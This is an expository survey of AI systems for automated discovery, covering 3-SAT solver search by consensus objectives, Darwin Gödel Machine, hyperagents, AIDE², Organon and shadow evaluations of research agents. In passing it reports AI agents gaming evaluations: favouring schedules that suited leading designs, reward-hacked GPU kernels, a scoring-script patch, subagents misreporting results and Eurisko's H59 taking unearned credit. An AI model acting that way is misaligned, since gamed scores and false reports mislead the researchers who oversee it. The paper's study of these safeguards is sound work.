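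flexibility = −0.13 + 0.22 × φ × ψ

For each building block of the protein, φ measures how loosely its neighbours hold it in place, and ψ measures how much it takes part in the protein's slowest large-scale motion. Both values, like the predicted flexibility, are relative to the rest of the same protein chain. The last revision saved 54.3 bits overall and made the formula itself 10.3 bits shorter. The formula accounted for 41% of the variance in the final data, compared with 68% for an earlier formula on a smaller and easier set of proteins.

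This revision may not count as discovery under the paper's own definition. The system could already calculate looseness and large-scale motion, and the revision added their product. Wang and Buehler treat the product as a new type because their description of the system allows that multiplication in the final stage but not in the previous one. But they wrote these descriptions after the run, and their account of the first revision already includes a different product. If the initial description had allowed products of any two features, the same step would have counted as search. To make the distinction between search and discovery a real test, researchers would have to write down the permitted types and operations before the run.

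The paper's other example, a network of 12 fibres, left even less room for invention. It used a standard statistical criterion to choose between a model based on the number of fibres and one that also used their directions.

*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) proposes systems that can revise more than their hypothesis space. It lists five things that people normally supply: the problem, its representation, the objective, the tools and the evaluator. These systems could revise the problem, the representation and the evaluator when the evidence called for it. For instance, if two mechanisms produce identical observations, more hypotheses will not help, and the system should look for a different measurement. If an improvement disappears on another split of the data, the evaluator may be at fault. The paper requires evidence from outside the model for any scientific claim,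 because a model's confidence in its own answer is not enough.

This is largely a research programme, although Yang and colleagues connect it to a working drug-discovery system called GALILEO. GALILEO designs peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, by combining computer analysis with robotic and manual laboratory work. Over five rounds, experimental results changed its later designs and led to a general design rule it could reuse. The researchers separate this single-domain result from their broader claim about general-purpose systems. Laboratory tests also address only the slower, more familiar form of the verifier gap, because a therapeutic peptide can take a long time to test, but the value of a better one is clear without any new concept.

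## Ranking candidates by many machine-written objectives

DiscoPER and Builder/Breaker could change their hypotheses, but people fixed the test that each hypothesis had to pass. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) let a system write new objectives while it searches. The system keeps all its objectives and ranks candidates by a weighted vote among them, a method the researchers call consensus objective aggregation. They hope that using many objectives will reduce the effect of a mistake in any one.

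### The problem and the agents

They tested the method on 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A solver has to set *N* true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause involves three variables and holds if at least one of them has the value the clause specifies for it. The test problems had 4.3 clauses per variable, which is close to the hardest ratio, and the generator built each problem around a hidden solution.

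The candidates are solvers that simulate a physical system called a digital memcomputing machine. Each variable moves continuously between −1 and 1. Each clause has a memory that grows while the clause is unsatisfied, and as it grows it pushes harder on the clause's variables. The researchers measured speed in simulation steps.

The research goal was a solver that stays fast on large problems. But large tests take a lot of computing, and a solver that does well with 100 variables may do badly with 1,000. The researchers therefore had to choose how to judge solvers from mostly small tests, and they left much of that choice to language models.

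Four language-model agents run the loop. The objective agent writes Python functions that turn a solver's test results into a score. The planner chooses high-ranking or neglected designs to build on and suggests directions. The designer writes the new solver code and runs the tests. After every 20 designs, a meta-agent reviews the objectives, adjusts their weights and advises the objective agent on what to write next. A conventional optimizer periodically tunes the numerical parameters of the best untuned design.

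People supplied the research goal, the starting solver, the first objective, the voting formula and the test schedule. The schedule uses 100 problems at each size, and each size is about 1.4 times the previous one, up to 2,560 variables. Every design is tested on the small problems, the top half of the consensus ranking on larger ones, and the top tenth on the largest. The objectives therefore cannot change the tests, but they affect which designs are tested on the larger problems. A design ranked too low may never produce the results that would show its strength.

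The objective agent's prompt includes the schedule and states that it will not change. In early experiments the agent could also propose new schedules, which caused three problems. Scores from different rounds were no longer comparable, because a design could seem to improve when its tests had become easier. The agent knew which designs were leading and tended to propose schedules that suited them. The researchers also had no standard for deciding whether a new schedule was better than the old one. They returned to a fixed schedule, so the system revised its objectives but not its experiments.

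### Turning agreement into votes

The vote starts by measuring how similarly each pair of objectives ranks the designs. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares two rankings one pair of designs at a time. Without ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1 and reversed rankings a τ of −1. The weight of objective *i* is proportional to

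max(median τ<sub>*i*</sub>, 0) × 0.9<sup>age</sup>

The median is taken over the objective's correlations with all the others, and age is the number of rounds since the agent wrote it. An objective that disagrees with most of the others gets no weight. One that is ten rounds old keeps about 35% of the weight it would have if it were new. The system scales the weights to add up to 1 and then gives each design *j* a consensus score:

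*C*<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> × *R*<sub>*ij*</sub>/(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of designs and *R*<sub>*ij*</sub> is design *j*'s rank under objective *i*, from 0 for the best to *n* − 1 for the worst, so lower scores are better. The score is a weighted Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank. Because only ranks matter, an objective that produces very large numbers has no extra influence.

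Suppose four objectives of the same age rank designs A, B and C:

| Objective | Ranking | τ with the other three | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1, 1/3, −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 1, 1/3, −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | A, C, B | 1/3, 1/3, −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | C, B, A | −1, −1, −1/3 | −1 | 0 |

Objectives 1 and 3 both rank A above B and C but order B and C differently, so their τ is (2 − 1)/3. Objective 4 has a negative median τ, so it is excluded from the vote. The consensus scores are 0 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.83 for C, so A wins with the lowest score. If all four objectives had counted equally, A would still have won with 0.25, and B and C would have tied at 0.625.

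### A faster solver

The main search produced 414 solver designs and 42 objectives. It began in separate workspaces, and the researchers later merged the best designs from each, along with those designs' ancestors. Design 340 came first in the consensus ranking. It changes one of the baseline solver's three equations by adding a small nudge for clauses that have failed for a long time but are close to holding.

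Zhang and colleagues compared it with a tuned version of the baseline on fresh problems. The table gives the median number of steps to a solution:

| Solver | 1,280 variables | 1,810 variables | 2,560 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 655,000 | 3,097,000 | more than 25 million |
| Design 340 | 35,000 | 125,000 | 655,000 |

On fresh problems, design 340 needed about 25 times fewer steps than a tuned baseline at 1,810 variables and more than 38 times fewer at 2,560. This comparison is fairer than an analysis against the original baseline, which had put the advantage at 1,810 variables at 67 times. On the original test problems, tuning cut design 340's own median at 1,810 variables from 691,000 steps to 96,000 without any change to the code.

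The improvement is large, but the baseline belongs to the same family of solvers, so the result doesn't show how design 340 compares with other kinds of 3-SAT solver. The improvement is also measured in steps, not seconds, and design 340 computes an extra term at every step. More importantly for the method, the planner, designer and tuner might have found an equally good solver with a single objective.

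### Consensus against a single objective

The researchers ran the same search engine with different objectives. They compared the runs by reach, the largest problem size at which a solver solved more than half of the 100 problems within its step limit. All the runs began with a solver with a reach of 453.

| What ranked the designs | Reach after 56 new designs | Final reach | New designs |
|---|---|---|---|
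| Full consensus | 905 | 1,280 | 166 |
| Consensus without the meta-agent | 905 | 905 | 166 |
| Expert's objective, run 1 | 1,280 | 2,560 | 166 |
| Expert's objective, run 2 | 640 | 640 | 166 |
| Share of problems solved at 320 variables | 453 | 453 | 62 |
| One graded objective written by a language model | 905 | 905 | 62 |
| Average-log objective, run 1 | 453 | 453 | 62 |
| Average-log objective, run 2 | 453 | 453 | 57 |

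People supplied the expert's objective at the start of the consensus search. It fits curves to a solver's results and predicts how much computation the solver would need at 2,000 variables. In one run, it led to the solver that took the fewest steps of all those tested at 2,560 variables, but in the other, the resulting solver barely improved on the starting point.

These results do not show that the consensus tracked the research goal better than a good single objective. The expert's two runs ended five sizes and one size above the start on the test schedule, an average of three, and the consensus run also ended three sizes up. After 56 designs, both approaches were two sizes up. The consensus may be more dependable, but one controlled run isn't enough to establish that. The main search reached 1,810, but it isn't comparable because it combined several workspaces and many more designs.

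The meta-agent's contribution is uncertain for the same reason. The consensus run with the meta-agent ended one size higher than the run without it, but two runs with the same expert objective differed by four sizes.

The consensus did better than the fixed objectives that made no progress, but the researchers chose some of the fixed objectives to expose known weaknesses, so the comparison doesn't show how often a language model would write a bad one. The only machine-written objective in the table kept pace with the consensus for as long as it ran.

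Zhang and colleagues accept that a well-chosen fixed objective can find strong solvers, but argue that the consensus provides a stable ranking and reduces reward hacking. Their clearest example is objective 17, which rewarded moderate success on many small problems even if a solver failed badly on large ones. It ranked design 340 at 390th out of 414, and its ten top-ranked designs were all in the bottom fifth of the consensus ranking. A search guided by objective 17 alone would probably have gone wrong, but the consensus gave it no weight.

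The tests on fresh problems are better evidence for the consensus than a supplementary analysis, because they don't depend on the vote. The analysis contains a stronger case for the consensus, based on the fact that only seven of the 42 objectives ranked design 340 first. But this counts against the other 35 only if design 340 really was the best design, and the analysis mostly judges the objectives by how closely they match the consensus.

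### When the majority is wrong

Voting helps only if the objectives make different mistakes. Suppose each of 15 objectives has a 70% chance of ordering a pair of designs correctly. A simple majority will be right about 95% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they all make the same errors.

Some objectives in the main search shared the same errors. Each test recorded the percentage of problems still unsolved but stopped once it fell below 50%, so a final figure of 49% meant only that the solver had passed. Objectives from two separate workspaces still ranked solvers with lower figures as better. The early objectives also relied on extrapolating from small problems. When the researchers merged the workspaces, these early objectives made up 16 of the 32 in the portfolio and held 55% of the weight, even after the reduction for age. The formula rated them as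 reliable because they agreed with one another.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't distinguish a well-informed majority from an echo chamber. They rely on the meta-agent to address this, because it can consider the research goal as well as the correlations. By its sixth review after the merger, the meta-agent had set the multipliers of all 16 early objectives to zero, and weight had moved to newer objectives that emphasized reach. The researchers had added the meta-agent partway through the project because the earlier objectives were so alike. In the first workspace that used it, the average τ between objectives was 0.36, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 in the two early workspaces. The lower τ shows that the objectives became more varied, but it doesn't measure their accuracy.

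The meta-agent's judgement is not fully independent of the vote either. Its prompt includes a warning that objectives which disagree with the others may be misleading, but also an instruction to check for objectives that rank failed designs highly. The meta-agent excluded several objectives, including the expert's, which had produced the best solver when used alone. Its multipliers also made little difference to the final ranking, as nine of the top ten designs were the same with or without them. The researchers present this as evidence of stability, but a ranking based on a shared error could be just as stable.

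A correct new criterion faces a further obstacle if it disagrees with the existing ones. Its weight starts at zero and stays there because the meta-agent can only multiply it. Zhang and colleagues see this as protection against the meta-agent promoting a bad outlier, but it would block a good one too. In the example with designs A, B and C, suppose objective 4 is right and C is the best design. If the objective agent writes three more objectives that rank C, B, A, those four will each have a median agreement of 1/3, while the median agreement of objectives 1 to 3 falls to zero. C then wins without any new evidence about the designs. The meta-agent could request such objectives, but it would first have to recognize that objective 4 was right.

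The main search did not test this case, because the reach-based objectives agreed with the older ones well enough to keep some weight. Their median τ averaged 0.40, compared with 0.49 for the early group. The system could therefore shift its emphasis without first accepting a criterion that conflicted with most of the others.

An alternative is to score the objectives themselves. *AI-assisted MemComputing*, an earlier conference abstract about the project, described an outer loop that would maximize an "alignment objective", a measure of how well a metric predicts and causally tracks the scientific goal. The later paper rejects optimizing a meta-objective because people would have to specify it too, and a search could exploit its flaws. The objection is fair, but the meta-agent also has to judge which objectives serve the goal, and it does so without an explicit formula.

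For 3-SAT, the researchers could check the objectives against outcomes by running a random sample of designs on large problems, including designs that the consensus ranks poorly. They could then give more weight to objectives whose rankings from small problems predicted the results. The paper suggests judging test schedules in a similar way, by whether they predict rankings under held-out conditions. Checking objectives against outcomes would take more computing than counting agreement, and it would work only where people can already recognize success on the larger problems.

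## Hyperagents: an editable improvement procedure under fixed evaluation

The system that searched for 3-SAT solvers could write new objectives, but the agents that planned and designed the solvers stayed as people had built them. Other researchers keep the objective fixed and let a system rewrite its improvement procedure, the part that determines how its next version will differ. If the system gets better at improving itself, later changes could come faster or help more.

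### From proofs to benchmark tests

The best-known theoretical design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. Its designer gives it a utility function, a formula for how good each outcome is. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the machine may make any change that provably gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The machine evaluates every change with its current utility function, so even though it can edit all its code, it could replace that function only if doing so scored higher under the old one.

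Nobody has found a practical way to produce such proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, note that a new testing tool may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another. They replaced the proof with a benchmark test. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with frozen weights and the code around it. The first agent has only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files.

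In each round, the DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reviews the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The DGM tests the resulting child and archives it if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in Python, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

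The DGM's agents could not change the step that proposed improvements to them. The researchers wrote the prompt for that step, which gave a language model the agent's code and the log of one attempted task and asked for one general improvement to the agent's coding ability. The DGM could still get better at improving itself, because rewriting an agent is a coding task and the benchmarks rewarded coding. In most other fields, such as poetry, getting better at the task doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code.

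### One program with two parts

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026, revised November 2026) removes the hand-made step in the DGM, a project Jenny Zhang also led, with Shengran Hu. It combines two agents in a single editable program. The task agent does the work that the benchmark scores, such as predicting whether a conference will accept a paper. The meta agent edits the program, including its own code. Its initial prompt is a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The meta agent also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left.

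Hyperagents are written in Python, so making the meta agent editable changes which programs the system can reach but not which programs it can express. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) proves more generally that revising the improver does not enlarge the set of problems that a system can solve in principle with fixed resources. Lu adds that this result does not limit practical improvement.

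The system keeps the DGM's archive and chooses parents at random, with probabilities proportional to

weight = 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(α − *m*)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*)

Here α is an agent's score, *m* is the average of the three best scores so far, and *n* is the number of working children the agent already has. Suppose the three best agents score 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, so *m* is 0.55. If the best agent has four children, its weight is 0.62/5, or about 0.12. An agent that scores 0.45 and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the system is more than twice as likely to pick it. Apart from the scores, the weight depends only on how many working children an agent has, whereas novelty search favors agents that behave differently from others.

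### What the hyperagents gained

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 rounds and compared median scores on test tasks that the agents never saw. Each run covered two jobs at once. In paper review, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether the conference had accepted it. In reward design, it wrote a reward function, the score from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The robot had to walk forward at a set speed during the search, but raise its torso as high as possible in the test.

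| Method | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customized by hand for each job | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents, meta agent never updated | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
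| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The full system did significantly better than the original DGM and both reduced versions. Its lead over the hand-customized DGM was not statistically significant in either job. The evidence therefore supports the claim that hyperagents don't need the customization, but not that they do better than a DGM that has it. In coding, where the original DGM needed no customization, hyperagents and the original DGM gained about the same amount. Hyperagents rose from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot benchmark, and the DGM rose from 0.142 to 0.307.

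The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the system learned about judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because it did not answer in the required format. A later agent that answered properly but accepted 99% of the papers was right 49% of the time, so a reviewer with no judgement would score about 0.5. The existing reviewer scored 0.630, and the system's lead over it is also uncertain, since a score of 0.71 on 100 papers has a standard error of about 0.045.

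Formatting complicates the comparison with the reduced versions too. An agent that gives readable answers to 100 yes-or-no questions will almost never get all of them wrong, so a median of exactly zero suggests that in most runs the chosen agent still could not produce readable answers. The scoring rules magnified this failure, because an agent that failed a small first batch in either job received zeros for all the remaining tasks. An unreadable paper review could therefore hide a good reward function. The experiment shows that an editable meta agent and an archive helped the system get past this obstacle, but it provides less evidence about how much they help afterwards.

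Reward design is a clearer example of progress. The existing reward function is based directly on the height of the robot's torso, so the robot learns to stand as tall as it can. It could get higher by jumping, but it would first have to crouch, which lowers the torso. This makes the objective deceptive, as in the finger-trap example. The full system's agents almost always wrote reward functions that made the robot jump, while agents from the customized DGM often wrote ones that left it standing. The hyperagents had learned to write a better objective for another learner, although the evaluation still used a measure of height that they could not change.

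The code changes behind these scores were fairly ordinary. In one run, an agent first told the reviewer to be "rigorous and critical". This proved unreliable, so a later agent added a checklist of weaknesses, with fixed rules for turning the list into a decision. For the robot, the largest improvement came from documenting which variables the simulator had, because earlier reward functions had crashed by using variables that did not exist.

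### Measuring the ability to improve

Better task scores don't show directly that the meta agent has improved. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@*k*, or imp@*k*. They freeze a meta agent, give it a starting task agent and let it produce up to *k* new versions. Then

imp@*k* = test score of the best new version − test score of the starting version

They pick the best version on separate validation tasks, so the test score does not influence the choice. With *k* set to 50, they applied the measure to grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a task none of the meta agents had worked on. The score was the share of solutions that the agent graded the same as a human expert did.

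The researchers transferred one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs. They chose the agent whose descendants had improved on it most on average, rather than the highest scorer, and considered only agents with at least three descendants. Before averaging, they multiplied each descendant's improvement by 0.6 for every generation separating it from the agent, so a gain of 0.10 counts as 0.06 in a child and 0.036 in a grandchild. This favours agents that produced better ones within few generations.

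The researchers then separated the two parts of each hyperagent by undoing the edits to one part and keeping the edits to the other:

| What they transferred | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

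Every run with a transferred meta agent scored at least 0.54, while the best run that transferred neither part scored 0.13. Runs that transferred both agents scored almost the same as runs that transferred only the meta agent. Of the five runs that transferred only the task agent, one reached 0.56 and the other four stayed below 0.20. When the researchers transferred agents from the customized DGM, the median score was 0.0. These results are the best evidence in the paper that the improvement procedure itself got better, and that the improvement was not specific to reviewing papers or training robots.

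It is less clear what the meta agents had learned. They had acquired code that analysed earlier test results, tracked scores over many rounds and stored written conclusions, all of which is useful in any field. One stored note contains a plan to correct a recent change that had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers. But the mathematics grader also started at zero because of unreadable output, so the imp@50 of 0.62 includes the benefit of fixing the format. A meta agent that looks at past results before editing will find that fault quickly, whereas the original prompt contained no instruction to look at them.

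Two further experiments help separate this early benefit from later ones. In the first, the researchers let the whole system keep changing for 200 rounds on mathematics grading. It reached 0.640 when it started with transferred hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from scratch, a difference that was not significant. Transfer seems to have sped up early progress more than it raised the final score.

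In the second, they paired a transferred meta agent with a hand-made grader that already worked. Over 200 rounds, the test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks that had guided the search, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. This gain of three or four points is probably a better estimate than 0.62 of what the method adds to a competent system, but it comes from a single reported result.

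How far these findings extend also depends on the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the edits in the non-coding tasks, and the older GPT-4o made the decisions about papers. A newer model might detect a formatting error in fewer than 50 rounds, which would remove much of the measured advantage, but it might also make better use of the freedom to edit.

### What stayed outside the editable program

A hyperagent could change the following parts of both its task agent and its meta agent, within a time limit for each round:

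- prompts and the code that reads the model's answers;
- tools, memory and logs;
- error handling and the order of steps;
- the number and arrangement of calls to the language model, including retries.

The hyperagent could not change the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also could not change how the system selected parents. Zhang and colleagues say they fixed these parts for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation and to keep runs comparable. An agent with access to its own score could claim unearned credit, as Eurisko's H59 did for other heuristics' discoveries. The researchers acknowledge that agents can still exploit weaknesses in the training score even when the test tasks are out of reach.

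Hyperagents reports a separate trial that loosened one of these limits. The system began by choosing parents at random, and the newest agent in the archive could rewrite the selection rule. The average test score over the two jobs was 0.428 with random selection throughout, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the researchers' rule. None of the differences was significant.

In every run, the agents arrived at versions of a known method called the upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to an agent's score that shrinks as the agent has more children:

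priority = score + *c* × √[ln(*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1)]

Here *N* is the total number of children in the archive, *n* is the number belonging to this agent, and *c* sets how much the search explores. If *N* is 50 and *c* is 0.1, an agent with no children gets a bonus of about 0.20, and one with nine children gets about 0.06. Later versions of the rule added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and some increased exploration when progress stalled. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these additions made the rules complicated and sensitive to their settings. The agents could rebuild standard search methods but did not find a method that beat a short formula written by people.

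Zhang and colleagues say that fixed evaluation makes experiments safer and more stable, but prevents hyperagents from changing how they are judged or which of them will have descendants. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and the researchers suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation signal may be the reason. It is just as plausible that progress slowed because the language model never improved, or because conference decisions are partly a matter of taste and no reviewer could predict them all. Running the same system with a stronger model and unchanged tests would show whether the evaluation was the limit.

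The paper also measures progress by rounds rather than computation. An evolved agent may call the language model more often than its ancestors did, so some of the improvement could come from extra computation. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement, which remains their long-term motivation.

### Rewriting a research agent

Paper review and reward design are not research loops, so the hyperagent results provide little direct evidence about automated research. In September 2026, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI described AIDE², a system whose inner agent runs research loops on tasks in machine-learning engineering, programming contests and agent design. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, including its rule for choosing what to try next, its memory and the way it picks a final answer.

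The system gives the inner agent a public score, then grades its chosen answer on private data. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if the average private grade beats the best so far. Every version has the same dollar budget, which covers both language-model use and experiments, so a new version can't win by spending more. The private grades are hidden from the inner loop, but the outer agent sees them after each attempt, and they are the outer loop's objective.

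In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them set a new best grade. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Choosing the highest of about a hundred noisy grades exaggerates the gain, so the tests on four outside benchmarks are better evidence. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four, including one that involved improving a weather-forecasting model, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

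The first version always worked on its best solution so far and included the full history in every prompt. The final version switches among five drafting styles, such as conservative changes and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps tries a new style on the best solution. It also replaces the history with a short summary, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Shorter prompts can allow more attempts within the same budget.

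One accepted change, a rule to avoid solutions with a lucky high score, never altered the choice when the researchers replayed it on the outside benchmarks. Another change affected the evaluation itself. A scoring script for one task failed on every test case if a single case crashed, and the new agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault rather than exploiting it, but the patch may still have raised the grade without making the agent better at research. Editable code could therefore affect how the scoring ran, even though the rule for selecting agents was fixed.

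The researchers checked for reward hacking on a separate set of tasks, in which agents wrote fast GPU kernels. They counted a kernel as a hack if its speed in isolation did not carry over to training a real network. The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the first agent to 32% (12 cases) for the last, compared with 39% (15 cases) for the production agent. The drop from the first agent is encouraging, but the three-case difference between the last agent and the production agent could easily be chance.

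AIDE² is less self-referential than its description as recursive self-improvement suggests. The production agent ran the outer loop throughout the main run and never changed. The improved inner agents did research but did not rewrite themselves. To see whether an improved agent would run the outer loop better, the researchers did an "ignition test", which compared the best agent from the first 50 steps with the production agent in that role, using three runs of 50 steps for each. The average final grade was 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The new agent approached its final level after about 20 steps, against about 40 for the production agent, but the researchers consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion.

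In the hyperagents' transfer test, the meta agents improved greatly on a one-sentence prompt. But no test showed that the full hyperagent system or its parent-selection rule beats a carefully built human alternative, or that AIDE²'s new agent beats one in the outer loop. An accelerating process would need to pass that harder comparison repeatedly.

### Revising the search while it runs

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei published in October, makes the recursion more direct by using one agent for both jobs. The agent improves its own methods while it works on a single problem. It chooses how many candidates to generate, examines the results and decides whether to revise itself before continuing. It can rewrite its search loop, tools, memory and instructions to the worker agents that write candidates, as well as the procedures it uses to judge its own revisions.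 It can also undo a change without losing the candidates and records gathered since. The official evaluator, the starting program and the limit of 100 candidates stay fixed.

The agent can add internal measurements, which lets it revise a working objective without changing the official score. On one GPU task, timings varied by about 5% between measurements, so a candidate could by chance look faster than it was. The agent began ranking candidates by the average of repeated measurements, and its best speedup over the standard implementation then rose from 3.29x to 5.93x.

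Another revision shows why the agent needed to check its own work. On a programming-contest problem, it wrote a survival rule backwards and kept the five weakest candidates. It later found the mistake and restored a discarded candidate, and the eventual winner descended from that candidate. The agent could notice the error because its revisions did not change the official scoring.

Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with three other systems that use language models to evolve programs. All used the same main language model and limit on candidates. Organon scored highest on all ten programming-contest problems, and its average of 2,479 on private test cases was 20.5% above that of EvoX, the next best system. Two problems account for more than half of that lead. EvoX can also revise its search strategy, but only in the components its designers chose, so the result is consistent with a benefit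 from wider freedom to revise the strategy.

The advantage was less consistent on other tasks. Organon won three of four GPU tasks but lost the fourth to EvoX, whose speedup was 2.75 to Organon's 2.29. It had the best result on one of three mathematical problems and came last of the four methods on a triangle-placement problem. On four computer-systems tasks, it won one by about 1%, led two by tiny margins and tied the other.

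The researchers report that on 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the agent first revised itself. This is weak evidence that the revisions helped, because the first one came after a median of only four candidates. Almost the whole search took place afterwards, so most of the improvement would probably have come then even if the revisions had done nothing. The limit on candidates also leaves out the computation the agent uses to study its records, build tools and repeat measurements.

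A direct test would run the same agent several times on each task with self-revision switched off. Ahmed and colleagues leave repeated runs and controlled ablations to future work. They also leave open whether a method Organon develops on one problem would help with the next, which the transfer test measured for hyperagents.

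## Open research questions: how agents choose and change direction

Hyperagents, AIDE² and Organon all worked on tasks that people had chosen and supplied with a score, so they could measure their progress after each attempt. Many research questions have no such score, so the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer, which approach to try first and when to give it up. Forecasts of self-improving AI depend heavily on whether agents can make these decisions, but the direct evidence comes from a few small studies and from AI companies' own figures.

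### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests don't measure well how agents choose and change direction. In a benchmark, the agent's task is to improve a fixed measure. Some developers instead submit AI-written papers to conferences, where acceptance depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

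Kirgis and colleagues used what they call a shadow evaluation, in which an agent receives the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's own authors grade its answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question. Some coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute suggested the idea, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the same team.

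Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper asked whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, with each trait as a position in a structured space. The TabPFN paper sought a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector should raise an alarm when a model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers, but not when the data changes harmlessly.

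The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Each had six days, $3,000 of language-model credit, additional credit for GPUs, a Linux machine and web access. It could use three outside AI reviewing tools and delegate work to subagents. One subagent reviewed the finished paper without seeing anything else. The researchers intervened to fix a software fault, extend the deadline from five days to six and ask for a more readable draft.

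The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the Personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper 1. The Personas agent had picked five traits by hand, trained the model on text full of words typical of those traits, and then measured the traits partly by counting such words. The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found none that worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

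The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing GPU machines and wrote code to reproduce their results. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions before the runs had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve. The reviewers also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with the results of their experiments.

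### Early commitment and unused criticism

Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within about ten hours. The Personas agent had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours, when it saw some basic positive results. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. Its tests were small experiments on artificial changes to the data, which could easily have missed a real effect.

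The agents began with their boldest ideas and rejected ideas on thin evidence, so they ended up with their weakest ones. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the Personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, including the hand-picked traits, but listed them alongside many minor complaints. The agents gave all the comments similar weight and mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

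Neither agent had run out of language-model credit. The Personas agent used just over a third of its credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time. The Personas agent used its extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed. Kirgis and colleagues don't count this as a fundamental change of approach, and by then the agent had little time to follow it up.

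The agents did not hide their failures. They began with more marketable claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them, and the researchers found no significant reward hacking. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. Readers could therefore see that the final papers fell short.

### How much two cases can show

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice one time in four. Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance of a weak acceptance or better, and their median estimate was 30%. If each paper had that chance, both would be rejected about half the time.

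The logs are more informative than the verdicts because they show similar mistakes on two unrelated questions. But the researchers had to interpret the logs, and they disagreed about what caused the mistakes. Some attributed them to a lack of creativity, and others to poor judgement or a tendency to fixate on an early belief.

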